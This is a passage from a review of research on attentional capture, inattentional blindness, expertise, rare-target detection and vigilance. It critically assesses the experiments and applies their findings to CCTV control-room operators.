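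Theeuwes concludes that attention goes first to the most salient item, the one that differs most from its surroundings, whatever the observer wants. The observer then takes time to reject that item and move on to the diamond. Two further results support this. A distractor less conspicuous than the diamond caused no delay. People also responded more slowly when a letter in the distractor conflicted with the one in the target than when the letters agreed, so their attention must have stayed on the distractor long enough for them to read it.

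Charles Folk, Roger Remington and James Johnston argued in 1992 that attention capture depends on the attentional set, meaning what a person is looking for. *The Nature of Unconscious Attention to Subliminal Cues* describes their experiment. Some people looked for a red target among white items, and others for a single target that appeared suddenly. Just before the targets appeared, a cue marked one of the four possible positions with either red dots among white ones or white dots that flashed up. Cues captured people's attention when they shared the feature people were looking for, whether that was the color red or a sudden appearance.

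Supporters of this view argue that the red circle does fit the searcher's goal. A person looking for the one diamond among circles can do the task by looking for whatever is different from the rest, which *Signal suppression makes search less effortful* calls "singleton-detection" mode. A red circle among green ones is also different.

Theeuwes replies that cues that don't match the goal also capture attention, but people disengage from them before the target appears, so their responses aren't delayed. On this account, salience determines where attention goes first, and goals determine how long it stays. The reply is hard to test with reaction times alone, because capture followed by a very quick release looks the same as no capture.

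**Learned suppression.** Nicholas Gaspelin and Steven Luck proposed a compromise, in which salient items always produce a signal that could draw attention, but observers can learn to suppress it before attention moves. They base this partly on eye movements. *Avoidance of capture by motion onset*, a 2026 paper, notes that people's eyes land on an oddly coloured distractor less often than on ordinary non-target items. If people were merely indifferent to the distractor, they should look at it about as often as at the other items.

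In *The Attentional Capture Debate*, Theeuwes (2023) disputed this solution and argued instead that people in a hard search examine a few items at a time, so a salient distractor outside this "attentional window" has no effect. Gaspelin, Egeth and Luck (2023), in *A Critique of the Attentional Window Account of Capture Failures*, objected that people in many of these studies had taken in enough of the display to guide their attention to the target's shape, so their attention could hardly have been that narrow. Lien and Ruthruff (2023), in *Shattering the Attentional Window*, pointed out that colour distractors can fail to capture attention in easy searches and that sudden onsets can capture it in hard ones. They think it matters more whether people are looking for any odd item or for a particular feature. Theeuwes now acknowledges two recent studies that varied the size of the window and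 found no effect on capture, so this part of his account looks weak.

Recordings from monkeys suggest how the salience and suppression accounts could both be right. The monkeys' eyes went straight to the target and never to the salient distractor. But neurons in a visual area of the brain first responded more strongly at the distractor's location, and about 150 milliseconds later their response there fell. Theeuwes interprets the early response as the distractor capturing attention without an eye movement. Someone who favours the suppression account could interpret it as the signal that the brain then suppressed.

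In another attempt at reconciliation, *Novel tests of capture by irrelevant abrupt onsets* allows that sudden events may capture attention regardless of goals as long as they are rare, and that most experiments may hide this effect by repeating the distractor. Drisdelle, Zivony and Eimer (2025) still describe the debate as vigorous in *Unpredictable singleton distractors in visual search can be subject to second-order suppression*. Rarity is the most useful part of the debate for camera operators, because the events that matter most to them are rare.

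### Surprise, and how quickly it wears off

Experiments in which the distractor appears only once produce much larger effects. In *First encounters*, Adam, Yang and Serences (2023) measured how strongly a salient distractor captures attention the first time people see it. According to Theeuwes, this first encounter delayed people by roughly 370 to 580 milliseconds, 9 to 15 times the usual effect. He suspects that part of the delay comes from surprise slowing people's return to the task.

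Surprise can also draw attention by itself. Horstmann (2005) examined the capture of attention by a single item in an unannounced colour. In one version of such experiments, people search briefly displayed letters for many trials, and then one position unexpectedly changes colour. People identify the letter there better if the new colour appears about 400 milliseconds before the letters, but there is no immediate benefit if the colour and letters appear together. Surprise therefore seems to draw attention more slowly than salience does, perhaps because the brain must first detect that something doesn't match what it expected.

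Surprise can make people worse observers. Ward, Simpson and Press (2026), in *Violating statistical structure impairs detection of deviant and incidental events*, asked people to watch for a change in a shape that kept appearing at about the same place on a large circle, and for a small grey ring that sometimes appeared at the centre. When the shape moved without warning to a different part of the circle, people became worse at detecting both changes in the shape and the ring, although the researchers had expected surprise to sharpen perception after a short delay. In their statistical model, a definite jump of a quarter of the way round cut the odds of detecting the ring by more than half, and a jump to the opposite side cut them by nearly three quarters. By the same logic, an operator startled by something in one part of a picture may briefly be more likely to miss a second event.

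People can miss even the object they are looking for when it unexpectedly becomes easy to see. In *A salient, expected target in an unexpected setting can produce inattentional blindness*, Ernst, Horstmann and colleagues (2025) had 25 people search for a circle among rings with tiny gaps. They missed the circle on 37 per cent of the trials where it was present. After 32 such trials the gaps became five times as wide, which should have made the circle obvious, but 36 per cent of people missed it on the first of these easy trials. On later easy trials they missed only 5 per cent. Ernst and colleagues call this a form of inattentional blindness, but "looked but failed to see" is a better description because the circle was not an unexpected object. The result still shows that expecting a hard search can be enough to make people miss an easy target.

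One exposure was enough for Ernst's observers to adjust. In other experiments, the effect of surprise faded over a few trials and then returned. *Wouldn't It Be Nice to Not Fall for It Twice?* (Fuchs-Leitner, Horstmann and Ansorge, 2026) reports an experiment in which people saw a target letter and another letter, one red and one green, whose colours swapped without warning after every 50 trials. Among the 16 people who went through three swaps, responses averaged 646 milliseconds before a swap, 950 in the first three trials after it and 723 in the next three. The second and third swaps slowed responses about as much as the first, even though people had seen both arrangements before. *Previously seen and expected stimuli elicit surprise* (Retell, Becker and Remington, 2016) had also found that neither earlier exposure nor advance knowledge fully prevents surprise.

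Ward and colleagues found that detection took several trials to recover after a single change but recovered immediately when changes came more often. Salient distractors also become less distracting faster when they are frequent, as *The dual impact of irrelevant visual onsets* reports for sudden onsets. In *Distinct underlying mechanisms contribute to learning-dependent distractor rejection*, people who had practised ignoring salient distractors were still better at it one or two days later, even though their knowledge of which colours and places to ignore had faded.

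These measurements all come from sessions of about an hour with coloured shapes, so they don't show how many days it takes an operator to stop reacting to something in a street. But they suggest that an event that stands out in an operator's first week, such as young men sprinting for the last bus, will draw less attention once the operator sees it every night. The same would apply to frequent software alerts, which also depend on drawing attention.

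### Fast movement

Before 2023, most researchers thought that movement did little to prevent inattentional blindness, since people missed moving crosses and walking gorillas. Wallisch and colleagues suspected that these objects had been too slow. They ran three studies on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and kept data from 4,493 of 5,911 recruits. They excluded people who already knew about inattentional blindness or had counted very badly, among others. Each remaining participant saw only one unexpected object, then said whether they had noticed anything unexpected and what it was. Two raters who did not know which version a person had seen judged the answers.

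**The gorilla film again.** In Study 1, 1,231 people watched either the original film, with the gorilla on screen for ten seconds, or one of three new films made at New York University. The noticing rates, in per cent, were:

| Film | Time on screen | Counting white | Counting black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, walking | 10 seconds | 63 | 92 |
| New, leaping | 10 seconds | 77 | 94 |
| New, faster | 6 seconds | 67 | 93 |
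| New, fastest | 2 seconds | 77 | 93 |

Almost everyone counting the black team noticed the gorilla at any speed, which left little room for speed to raise the rate. Among those counting the white team, more people noticed the fastest gorilla than the original one, although it was on screen for only a fifth as long. They noticed a leaping gorilla as often as the fastest one, even though it took ten seconds to cross.

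Wallisch and colleagues acknowledge that the films also differed in their passing patterns and background clutter. The safest comparison is between the two new films with a faster gorilla, where the noticing rate rose from 67 to 77 per cent, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

They also admit that it is now hard to find people who don't know the gorilla film, and they contrast their noticing rates with the much lower ones from 1999. But those lower rates come from the transparent film, while the version they reused appears to be the chest-thumping one, in which more people noticed the gorilla in 1999. The rise since then may therefore be much smaller than it looks.

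**Speed on its own.** Study 2 used the easier version of the dot-counting task and Study 3 used the harder one, both with five black dots and five white ones. In Study 2 (1,242 people), the triangle was always black and moved at one of 12 speeds. In Study 3 (2,020 people), it could be black or white and could also move more slowly than the dots. The table shows the percentage of people who noticed the triangle at the main speeds. "Mismatched" means the triangle was the colour of the dots people were ignoring.

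| Triangle's relative speed | Study 2, mismatched | Study 2, matched | Study 3, mismatched | Study 3, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | not tested | not tested | 14 | 40 |
| ½ | not tested | not tested | 15 | 50 |
| 1 | 21 | 81 | 9 | 61 |
| 2 | 29 | 83 | 15 | 66 |
| 4 | 56 | 94 | 30 | 77 |
| 8 | 75 | 92 | 48 | 73 |

In Study 2, the share of people who noticed a mismatched triangle rose from 21 to 75 per cent as its relative speed went from 1 to 8, even though its time on screen fell from 6 seconds to 0.75. This fits Wood and Simons's finding that people notice an object early or not at all, which would mean that a fast object's short time on screen hardly reduces its chance of being noticed. According to the figures in the methods, the slowest triangle moved a quarter faster than the dots (1.5 degrees of visual angle per second, against 1.2), although Wallisch and colleagues describe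 the two speeds as equal. The difference hardly affects the trend.

Study 2 had two confounds, both acknowledged in the paper. A faster triangle was also less like the dots, so people may have noticed it because of that difference rather than its speed. The triangle was also always black, so the effect might have been limited to black objects.

Study 3 dealt with colour convincingly, as black and white triangles gave the same results. It also tested likeness by comparing triangles that moved at a quarter of the dots' speed with triangles that moved at four times their speed. Both differ from the dots by the same factor, so people should have noticed them about equally often if difference alone mattered. When the triangle was mismatched, 14 per cent of people noticed the slow one and 30 per cent the fast one, although the slow one was on screen for 13 seconds and the fast one for less than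 a second. Each doubling above the dots' speed added about 11 percentage points to the noticing rate, whereas slowing the triangle below their speed made no reliable difference.

Similarity may still play a part. People noticed the mismatched triangle least when it moved at the dots' speed, as one would expect if similarity to the ignored dots made it harder to notice. Wallisch and colleagues concede that people may also have noticed the slower triangles slightly more often just because they were visible for longer, and that their data can't separate the two explanations.

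The paper's claim that people readily notice fast objects whether or not they attend to them is too strong. In Study 3, 52 per cent of people missed a triangle of mismatched colour at the highest speed, despite the paper's statement that a majority noticed mismatched objects at high speeds. Speed made a large difference, but it did not offset the effect of mismatched colour.

Earlier experiments that found no benefit from speed had tested only a narrow range of speeds. In the 2016 study by Kreitz and colleagues, for instance, the fast object moved only 1.6 times as fast as the objects people were tracking. In Wallisch's data, speed has little effect on noticing until the unexpected object moves about twice as fast as the tracked objects.

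### A running person and a bag

None of these experiments used surveillance footage, so what follows is inference. Suppose an operator is following a shoplifter through a crowd walking at 1.4 metres per second, and someone else starts to run at 5 metres per second, about three and a half times as fast. At that relative speed, 30 to 60 per cent of Wallisch's participants noticed a mismatched triangle. The runner therefore has a fair chance of being noticed, and a better one if they resemble the person the operator is following.

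Several things could reduce that chance. Wallisch's dots all moved at one speed, but a street may also contain cyclists and cars that move faster than a runner. Speed on the screen also depends on distance from the camera, so someone strolling past the lens can cross the picture faster than someone sprinting at the far end of the road. When a camera pans, the whole scene moves. *Avoidance of capture by motion onset* reports that people searching for a target can learn to keep moving distractors from slowing them down, so movement does not always capture attention.

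Suppose someone puts a bag down beside a bench. The person moves no faster than the crowd, their legs partly hide the bag as it gradually comes into view, and the bag then stays still. It may share a colour with whatever the operator is looking for, but it has almost none of the other features that helped people notice objects in these experiments. Even if the bag remains in view for an hour, the laboratory results give little reason to expect that an operator who missed its arrival and is still busy with the shoplifter will notice it later.

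Instructions could help operators notice the bag more than the runner. If an operator is told to look for unattended luggage, the bag fits their attentional set and is no longer unexpected. But operators can only prepare for events that somebody has thought of, and while they are following the shoplifter, their attentional set is likely to shift to the shoplifter's appearance.

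## Experiments on people watching security footage, and whether experience helps

Few researchers have tested inattentional blindness with security footage. *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?* (Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer, 2014) reports the most direct experiment. Half of the viewers could have seen a woman leave a parcel while they were watching something else.

### The parcel and the pirate

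The researchers recruited 88 soldiers on duty overseas who regularly watched security cameras for work, and 88 university students and staff who had never done so. They asked everyone to imagine being a CCTV operator and to describe aloud anything that might be a threat, as if to a colleague at the scene. They discarded data from five people who said nothing about the main event, which left 84 soldiers and 87 novices.

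The main event lasted 50 seconds and was set in an alley in daylight. A woman with a bicycle pushed and argued with three other people, then appeared to do a drug deal with two of them while the third stole her bicycle. About 30 seconds in, another woman walked into the background. In the version shown to half of the viewers, she put a parcel on the ground, looked straight into the camera and left. In the version shown to the others, she wore a pirate costume with an eye patch and a parrot on her shoulder. She was in view for 9 seconds in both versions. When the researchers asked 20 other people to look out for her, all of them saw her.

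After the video, viewers answered increasingly specific questions and had to describe what they had seen. By this measure, 66 per cent missed her. The figure was 55 per cent among viewers shown the parcel and 79 per cent among those shown the pirate.

The most likely reason for the difference is attentional set, since people watching for threats are more prepared to notice a parcel than a parrot. However, the woman with the parcel also moved more, because she bent down and stood up again. Näsholm and her co-authors doubt that this mattered, because about as many people noticed the gorilla when it stopped to thump its chest as when it only walked through. But only 12 people watched each of those films, so the comparison can't rule out an effect of movement.

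The miss rate depends heavily on what counts as noticing. The researchers also transcribed what people had said during the video, and scored both the transcripts and the questionnaires in two ways. Strict scoring required a correct description, while lenient scoring accepted any mention of someone in the background. The percentages of people who missed the woman were:

| Measure | Everyone | Parcel | Pirate |
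|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, strict | 66 | 55 | 79 |
| Questionnaire, lenient | 39 | 24 | 54 |
| Spoken report, strict | 80 | 70 | 89 |
| Spoken report, lenient | 57 | 54 | 60 |

Many people apparently saw someone without taking in who she was or what she was doing. One of them described a "man with a saxophone". The lenient figures may be too generous. The researchers admit that asking people whether they had noticed anything unusual may have led some to make something up. Nobody watched a version without the woman, so there is no false-alarm rate to correct for this.

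More people described the woman afterwards than mentioned her at the time. If people had seen her and then forgotten her, we would expect the opposite, so Näsholm and colleagues conclude that forgetting does not explain the misses. This argument is weaker than they suggest, because someone busy describing a fight may see a pirate and not mention her, either for lack of time or because a pirate is no threat. The spoken reports are still the best guide to what would happen in a control room. Only 30 per cent of viewers would have given a colleague at the scene an accurate description of the woman with the parcel.

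Whether people who missed the parcel were inattentionally blind is also debatable. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) argues that a proper test needs a primary task that people can complete without detecting the unexpected object. The task meets this condition better for the pirate than for the parcel, because anyone told to report possible threats should report an abandoned parcel. This makes the result worse for a control room, since about half of the viewers failed to report something their instructions covered.

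Drivers make similar mistakes. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment in which people looked at photographs of roads for a second and a half and judged whether each was safe to drive on. Ten per cent did not report a child running towards the road, and more than half did not report a pedestrian standing close to the road.

### The soldiers' experience and the length of the watch

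The soldiers did no better than the novices. By the strict questionnaire measure, 57 of the 84 soldiers (68 per cent) and 57 of the 87 novices (66 per cent) missed the woman. With groups of this size, the soldiers' true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 percentage points lower than the novices' to 17 points higher. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from experience, but not against a modest one. Experience should have helped most with the parcel, yet 61 per cent of soldiers missed it, compared with 50 per cent of novices, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

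The soldiers had five years' experience on average, but they may have watched cameras for only four to eight hours a month. The researchers conservatively estimate an average of 250 hours each, which a full-time operator would work in about seven weeks. The soldiers had also learned to recognize trouble around a military site, which may not help much in spotting a bicycle theft in an alley. Those with more than ten years' experience did no better than the rest, but there were only 16 of them.

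The length of the video made no clear difference either. Half of the viewers saw one minute of empty alley before the main event, and the other half saw 42 minutes, during which 17 people walked through. The miss rates were 65 and 68 per cent. Näsholm and her co-authors had expected a larger gap because detection falls over time in many other monitoring tasks. But in their video, a noisy-looking quarrel began in an almost empty alley half a minute before the woman appeared, which gave bored viewers an obvious signal to start concentrating again. The result suggests that a dull wait does little harm once an operator is attending to an incident, but it is weak evidence about whether the operator would notice the incident starting.

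These results come from one staged scene, shown on one screen in good-quality colour. Real operators watch many more pictures, often of worse quality, and would probably miss more. But they can also zoom in or replay the recording, which these viewers could not. The 66 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how much operators miss at work.

### Other experiments with security footage

Before the pirate experiment, Stedmon, Harris and Wilson had found that a high percentage of people watching CCTV footage missed a significant event. They were not testing for inattentional blindness and only afterwards suggested an explanation, change blindness. Näsholm and colleagues think inattentional blindness is the better name. Either way, an explanation suggested after seeing the results is weak evidence about the cause.

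In *CCTV observation*, Graham, Sauer and colleagues tested change blindness. They showed 147 people a two-minute video of a doctor's waiting room that switched between two cameras every five seconds. During one switch, two men swapped places. Immediately afterwards, in one version, a man stole a phone that a woman had left on a chair, and in the other, the woman came back for it. Only 36 (24 per cent) of the viewers noticed the swap. An operator who missed such a swap could direct the police to the wrong man.

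The researchers told some viewers to detect a crime and others to detect anything unusual, and gave the rest no instruction. The groups' noticing rates were 27, 26 and 21 per cent respectively, too close to show any effect. This is not very surprising, because neither instruction gives people a reason to remember who is sitting where. Some operators receive instructions as broad as "look out for incidents", which may be equally unhelpful.

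Graham and her co-authors also tracked viewers' eyes. Viewers whose gaze rested longer on the men in the five seconds before the swap were more likely to notice it, but how they looked at the men afterwards made no difference. This makes sense, since people can only spot a swap if they have taken in the original arrangement. However, the statistical evidence is borderline, and another result from the same five seconds is a reason for caution. People watching the theft video looked at the men less often than people watching the other video, even though the two videos were still identical at that point. The researchers suggest that viewers may have understood the events differently, but chance is a simpler explanation.

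Howard, Troscianko and colleagues (2013), in *Suspiciousness perception in dynamic scenes*, compared how 11 operators from Manchester City Council's control room and 33 novices, all students, judged behaviour. Everyone watched one-minute clips from ten of the city's cameras and pushed a joystick further forward the more suspicious the scene seemed. On average the two groups found the clips equally suspicious, but the operators agreed with one another more than the students did about how suspicious a scene was and where to look.

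The operators' agreement does not show that their ratings were accurate, though. The researchers had no correct answers to compare the ratings with, and operators who had all learned the same bad habit would also agree. The difference in the ratings may also be partly an artefact of group size. Howard and colleagues describe the disagreement within each group as a "range", and if this means the gap between the highest and lowest rating, it would tend to be larger for 33 people than for 11. The eye-movement result is more solid because its measure depends less on the number of people. But the operators also knew these streets from work, which may have mattered as much as their skill at watching cameras.

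On the clips that both groups saw, the operators were slower to respond, with joystick ratings following changes in gaze by about 1.1 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for the students. The University of Bristol's press release *'Waiting strategy' helps street camera operators to judge suspicious events* gives the operators' delay as two seconds, but that figure includes clips the students never watched. It suggests that operators may wait deliberately to judge more accurately. This is speculation, since nobody measured accuracy and the correlation between gaze and ratings was very weak (−0.07 for the operators).

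An earlier study by Troscianko and colleagues (2004) did have an outcome to check against. According to Howard and her co-authors, it showed that people watching CCTV footage could anticipate antisocial behaviour shortly before it happened. Graham and colleagues report that the viewers relied on body position and gesture. This ability is useful to operators when they are already watching someone, but it doesn't help with a person they haven't noticed.

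### Gorillas on lung scans, basketball courts and fingerprints

Psychologists have studied expertise more thoroughly in other jobs. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to scroll through five stacks of lung scan images and search for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. In the last stack, the researchers had added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, that faded in and out over five images. Twenty radiologists (83 per cent) missed it, and eye tracking showed that more than half of them had looked directly at it.

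All 25 people without medical training missed the gorilla too. Some writers take this as a sign that expertise gave the radiologists a little protection. Hults and colleagues disagree, because only four people in the study noticed the gorilla, too few to show a difference between the groups.

Memmert (2006) showed the original gorilla film to 24 basketball players with about 12 years' experience and to 24 novices, and asked them to count the white team's passes. Fifteen of the players noticed the gorilla, compared with eight of the novices.

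Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022), in *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?*, offer a possible explanation for both results. Expertise should free up attention only if it makes the primary task nearly automatic. Counting passes may be close to automatic for someone who has played for 12 years. The radiologists were better than the novices at finding nodules, but they still found only 55 per cent of them, so the search was hard for them and probably left them little attention to spare.

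An easier task does not always help, however. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, asked 40 professional fingerprint analysts and 40 novices to decide whether pairs of prints matched. The analysts were right 93 per cent of the time and the novices 69 per cent. For half of each group, the last pair included a print with a large gorilla drawn across it in thickened ridges. Two of 20 analysts noticed it, compared with 9 of 20 novices, although the analysts typically spent about twice as long on that pair. For the other half, the gorilla was small and near the edge of the print, and 6 of 20 analysts and 4 of 20 novices noticed it.

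Robson and Tangen think the fingerprint analysts missed the large gorilla because of their expertise. Analysts learn to disregard the thickness of ridges because it changes with the pressure of the finger. The evidence is less clear than it first appears, because the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant when the researchers counted only people who mentioned the gorilla before anyone asked.

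If experts learn what to ignore, they should be better at noticing things that matter in their work and worse at noticing irrelevant things. Some results fit this well. Simons and Schlosser (2017) put a pistol on the dashboard of a car in a simulated traffic stop, and 33 per cent of 75 experienced police officers missed it, compared with 58 per cent of 100 trainees. Pammer and colleagues (2018) showed photographs of roads to ordinary drivers and to paramedics who had completed special driver training. The paramedics noticed pedestrians more often (55 per cent against 42 per cent), but none of the 32 paramedics shown a rubbish bin noticed it, while 7 of 37 ordinary drivers did.

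Other results suggest the opposite. Certified anaesthetists watching a simulated operation were less likely than medical students to notice that the patient's head had moved or that a catheter was leaking, although both problems are directly relevant to an anaesthetist's job. Averaged over the two problems, 32 per cent of the anaesthetists noticed, compared with 61 per cent of the students.

Ekelund and colleagues combined 14 comparisons of experts and novices, covering 1,153 people. Two of the comparisons came from the pirate experiment, one for the parcel and one for the pirate. Overall, 56 per cent of experts and 62 per cent of novices missed the unexpected object. The researchers estimated a weighted average odds ratio of 1.33, meaning that the odds of noticing (the number who notice divided by the number who miss) were a third higher for experts. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran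 from 0.78 to 2.28, so experience could make no difference on average, or even make people slightly less likely to notice.

The effect of expertise also varies widely between jobs and objects. The researchers calculated that the odds ratio in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from 0.26 to 6.76. If 38 per cent of novices in that study noticed the object, between 14 and 81 per cent of experts could notice it. A manager can therefore infer very little from someone's expertise about whether they will notice a particular unexpected event.

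The object's relevance to the expert's job did not clearly explain these differences. Experts had a larger advantage with irrelevant objects (odds ratio 2.10) than with relevant ones (1.13). Only five of the 14 comparisons used irrelevant objects, and Ekelund and her co-authors strongly advise against reading much into the result. It is still plausible that expertise helps people notice what matters in their job, but the support for this comes from a few favourable examples.

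A much larger study of doctors found no sign that years in the job help them notice something completely irrelevant to their task. Hults and colleagues describe an online survey in which 699 anaesthetists and trainees assessed patients' records, one of which included a chest X-ray with a gorilla's head hidden in the shadow of the heart. Only 34 people (5 per cent) reported it. The rate was 5.4 per cent among those with up to five years' experience and 2.7 per cent among those with 16 years or more, although the second figure represents only two people.

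Radiologists also miss unexpected things that matter to patients. In another study in the same review, 50 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, and the last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three missed the breast mass and 15 missed the lymph nodes. Neither years of experience nor the number of chest scans read each week predicted who would notice.

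Specific instructions seem to help experts much more than extra experience does. Hults and her colleagues also describe a study of 60 patients with known lesions. Radiologists doing a routine reading of the MRI scans missed the lesions in 21 patients, while two radiologists who knew to look for that type of lesion missed them in only four or five on average. Spiegel (2013) reports that Drew draws a similar lesson from the gorilla study. He thinks people should choose the instructions they give to radiologists and security staff carefully, because these partly determine what the searchers see.

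### Choosing operators who notice more

The evidence that some people are naturally good at noticing things is weak, so employers may not be able to recruit for this talent if experience doesn't reliably help. *Individual differences in inattentional blindness* (2024), a meta-analysis of 74 groups of people, found little evidence that any of 14 measures of cognitive ability or 19 measures of personality predicted who would notice an unexpected object. Most of the measures appeared in only a few small studies, so the meta-analysis could have missed modest effects.

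Working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, seems the most obvious candidate for predicting who will notice unexpected objects. *Working memory and inattentional blindness* (2012) reported two large experiments in which people with better working memory were better at tracking moving objects but no more likely to notice an unexpected one. In *Inattentional Blindness and Individual Differences in Cognitive Abilities* (2015), Kreitz, Furley and colleagues used four noticing tasks, and working memory predicted noticing in only one of them, fairly weakly. However, *Predicting noticing*, a study at the University of Illinois, found that people who were good at deliberately searching for changes were also somewhat more likely to notice an unexpected object.

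Part of the difficulty is that researchers usually get only one answer from each person, because the surprise wears off. A single yes or no is a very unreliable measure of a person, just as one question would make a poor intelligence test.

*Are individual difference in inattentional blindness related to cognitive abilities or personality* (Frischkorn, 2024) describes a plan by Simons and colleagues to reduce this problem by testing 2,000 people on three noticing tasks. Ruben Arslan, who reviewed the plan, used a simulation to show how much an unreliable measure can weaken a correlation. He assumed that people differ in an underlying tendency to notice things, and that some personality trait correlates at nearly 0.3 with this tendency. The trait's correlation with noticing in any one task was then only 0.07 or 0.08.

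Some people may be better at noticing unexpected events, although studies so far have mostly failed to find them. Employers would also have trouble identifying them, because they face the same measurement problem as researchers and many applicants will already know the gorilla film.

Selecting the right operators is more promising for tasks in which they know what they are looking for. Hults and colleagues mention that conscientiousness predicted how many targets airport baggage screeners missed in a search task. Ability tests also predict performance on many tasks that require people to control their attention deliberately. An employer might reasonably use such tests to find people who are good at following a suspect from a description.

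For truly unexpected objects, Hults and her co-authors recommend a second look by someone with a different task or different expectations. In a control room, a colleague who isn't following the shoplifter would be more likely to notice the man who has collapsed at the edge of the frame, but would have to leave other cameras unwatched while checking.

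## Rare events and long watches

Operators also miss events that they are looking for and would recognise at once. They miss a larger share of these events when the events are rare (the prevalence effect) and as a watch goes on (the vigilance decrement). Both effects differ from inattentional blindness because the observer knows what the target is and, in most of the experiments, has no other task.

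### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search simulated X-ray images of baggage and say whether each contained a target. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the bags contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 cases of breast cancer and 50 healthy cases into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases together and missed a much smaller percentage of the cancers than the hospital had missed in daily screening.

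Rarity could have this effect by raising the criterion, so that people need more evidence before they say yes. It could also make them give up the search sooner, or lower their sensitivity. The best evidence on the criterion and sensitivity comes from *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), which combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The criterion averaged 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1). Sensitivity barely differed (0.13, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37). The 1.8 may be too large, because smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. However, only a very large bias could explain the whole shift.

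A higher criterion is a sensible response to rarity if all mistakes count equally. In signal detection theory, the criterion that produces the fewest mistakes is

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

where p is the share of clips that contain a target and ln is the natural logarithm. Take operator A from the first section, who has a d′ of 2. If half of the clips show a theft, the best criterion is 0 and A catches 84 per cent of thefts. If one clip in a hundred does, the best criterion is 2.3 and A catches only 10 per cent. Out of 10,000 clips, A would then miss 90 of the 100 thefts and raise about 5 false alarms. With a neutral criterion A would miss only 16 thefts, but would raise nearly 1,600 false alarms. Most employers would rather have a few wasted looks than a missed assault, but an operator's daily experience is that "no" is nearly always the right answer.

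Giving up early also matters, at least with still pictures. In an eye-tracking study by Peltier and Becker, 76 per cent of the misses at 10 per cent prevalence were targets that people had never looked at. This fits the meta-analysis better than it seems to, because someone who stops searching and answers "no" will also appear to have a higher criterion. In some experiments people may get used to pressing "no" and do it too quickly, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

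An operator watching live video can't end the search early by pressing a "no" button. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, tested whether people would still miss more targets when targets were rare. Some people searched still displays of 24 letters, while others watched 24 letters drift continuously across the screen for 24 minutes and pressed a key only when they saw a target. Averaged over both kinds of display, people detected 48 per cent of targets when these appeared in 40 per cent of the six-second periods, and 44 per cent when they appeared in 10 per cent. There was no sign that movement made the difference smaller. People watching moving letters found only 37 per cent of targets when these were rare.

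The researchers suggest that when a target is rare, an item has to resemble it more strongly before people take a closer look. Participants found moving targets mostly in the upper middle of the screen, as if they kept their eyes there and waited for letters to drift past. An operator who watched a busy street this way would probably miss events at the edges of the picture. In this experiment, though, rarity was a minor problem compared with the difficulty of the task, since people missed more than half of the common moving targets too.

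In the analysis by Caruso and colleagues, the criterion rose by almost one standard deviation more when experimenters told people after every trial whether they had been right. Operators rarely get such feedback, so the experiments may exaggerate the effect in control rooms. But the criterion also rose more when targets were rarer. In most of the experiments, 2 to 5 per cent of trials had a target, far more often than most cameras show an incident, which could make the experiments understate the effect instead.

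### Why detection falls during a watch

Norman Mackworth studied the vigilance decrement during the Second World War, after radar operators became worse at detecting targets over long watches. In his 1948 clock test, British military personnel watched a pointer move around a dial in single steps and reported the occasional double step. Noyes notes in a short history of this research that people detected fewer double steps over time and took longer to respond to them.

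Performance usually falls in the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of the drop in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. The size of the drop depends on the task. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a drop of 15 per cent over half an hour of monotonous work.

Researchers have argued since 1963 about whether sensitivity falls during a watch or the criterion rises. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the dispute. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that the criterion rose and sensitivity did not fall, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that sensitivity fell. In the 1970s Raja Parasuraman concluded that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. A 1995 meta-analysis found that sensitivity fell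 in the vast majority of 138 experimental conditions.

Some of those falls may be artefacts, because people in these experiments raise so few false alarms. Suppose an observer's true d′ stays at 3 while their criterion rises from 1 to 1.5. Their hit rate falls from 69 to 50 per cent, and their false-alarm rate from 0.6 to 0.1 per cent. With only 100 harmless events in each period, they may well raise no false alarms in either. Researchers often replace a zero with half a false alarm, which here gives a rate of 0.5 per cent. The measured d′ then falls from 3.1 to 2.6, although the observer's sensitivity hasn't changed.

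Thomson and colleagues tested this idea by asking people to watch for the names of four-legged animals. For one group, they mixed in the names of similar creatures, which produced more false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to fall when the researchers analysed all the words together, but not when they compared the targets only with the similar creatures.

People may also stop paying attention for a while. These lapses lower both hits and false alarms, and are easy to mistake for a change in sensitivity or criterion. When researchers reanalysed one large study with a method that allows for lapses, they found evidence for lapses instead of lost sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate still think it would be wrong to dismiss every reported fall in sensitivity. Studies more consistently find that the criterion rises.

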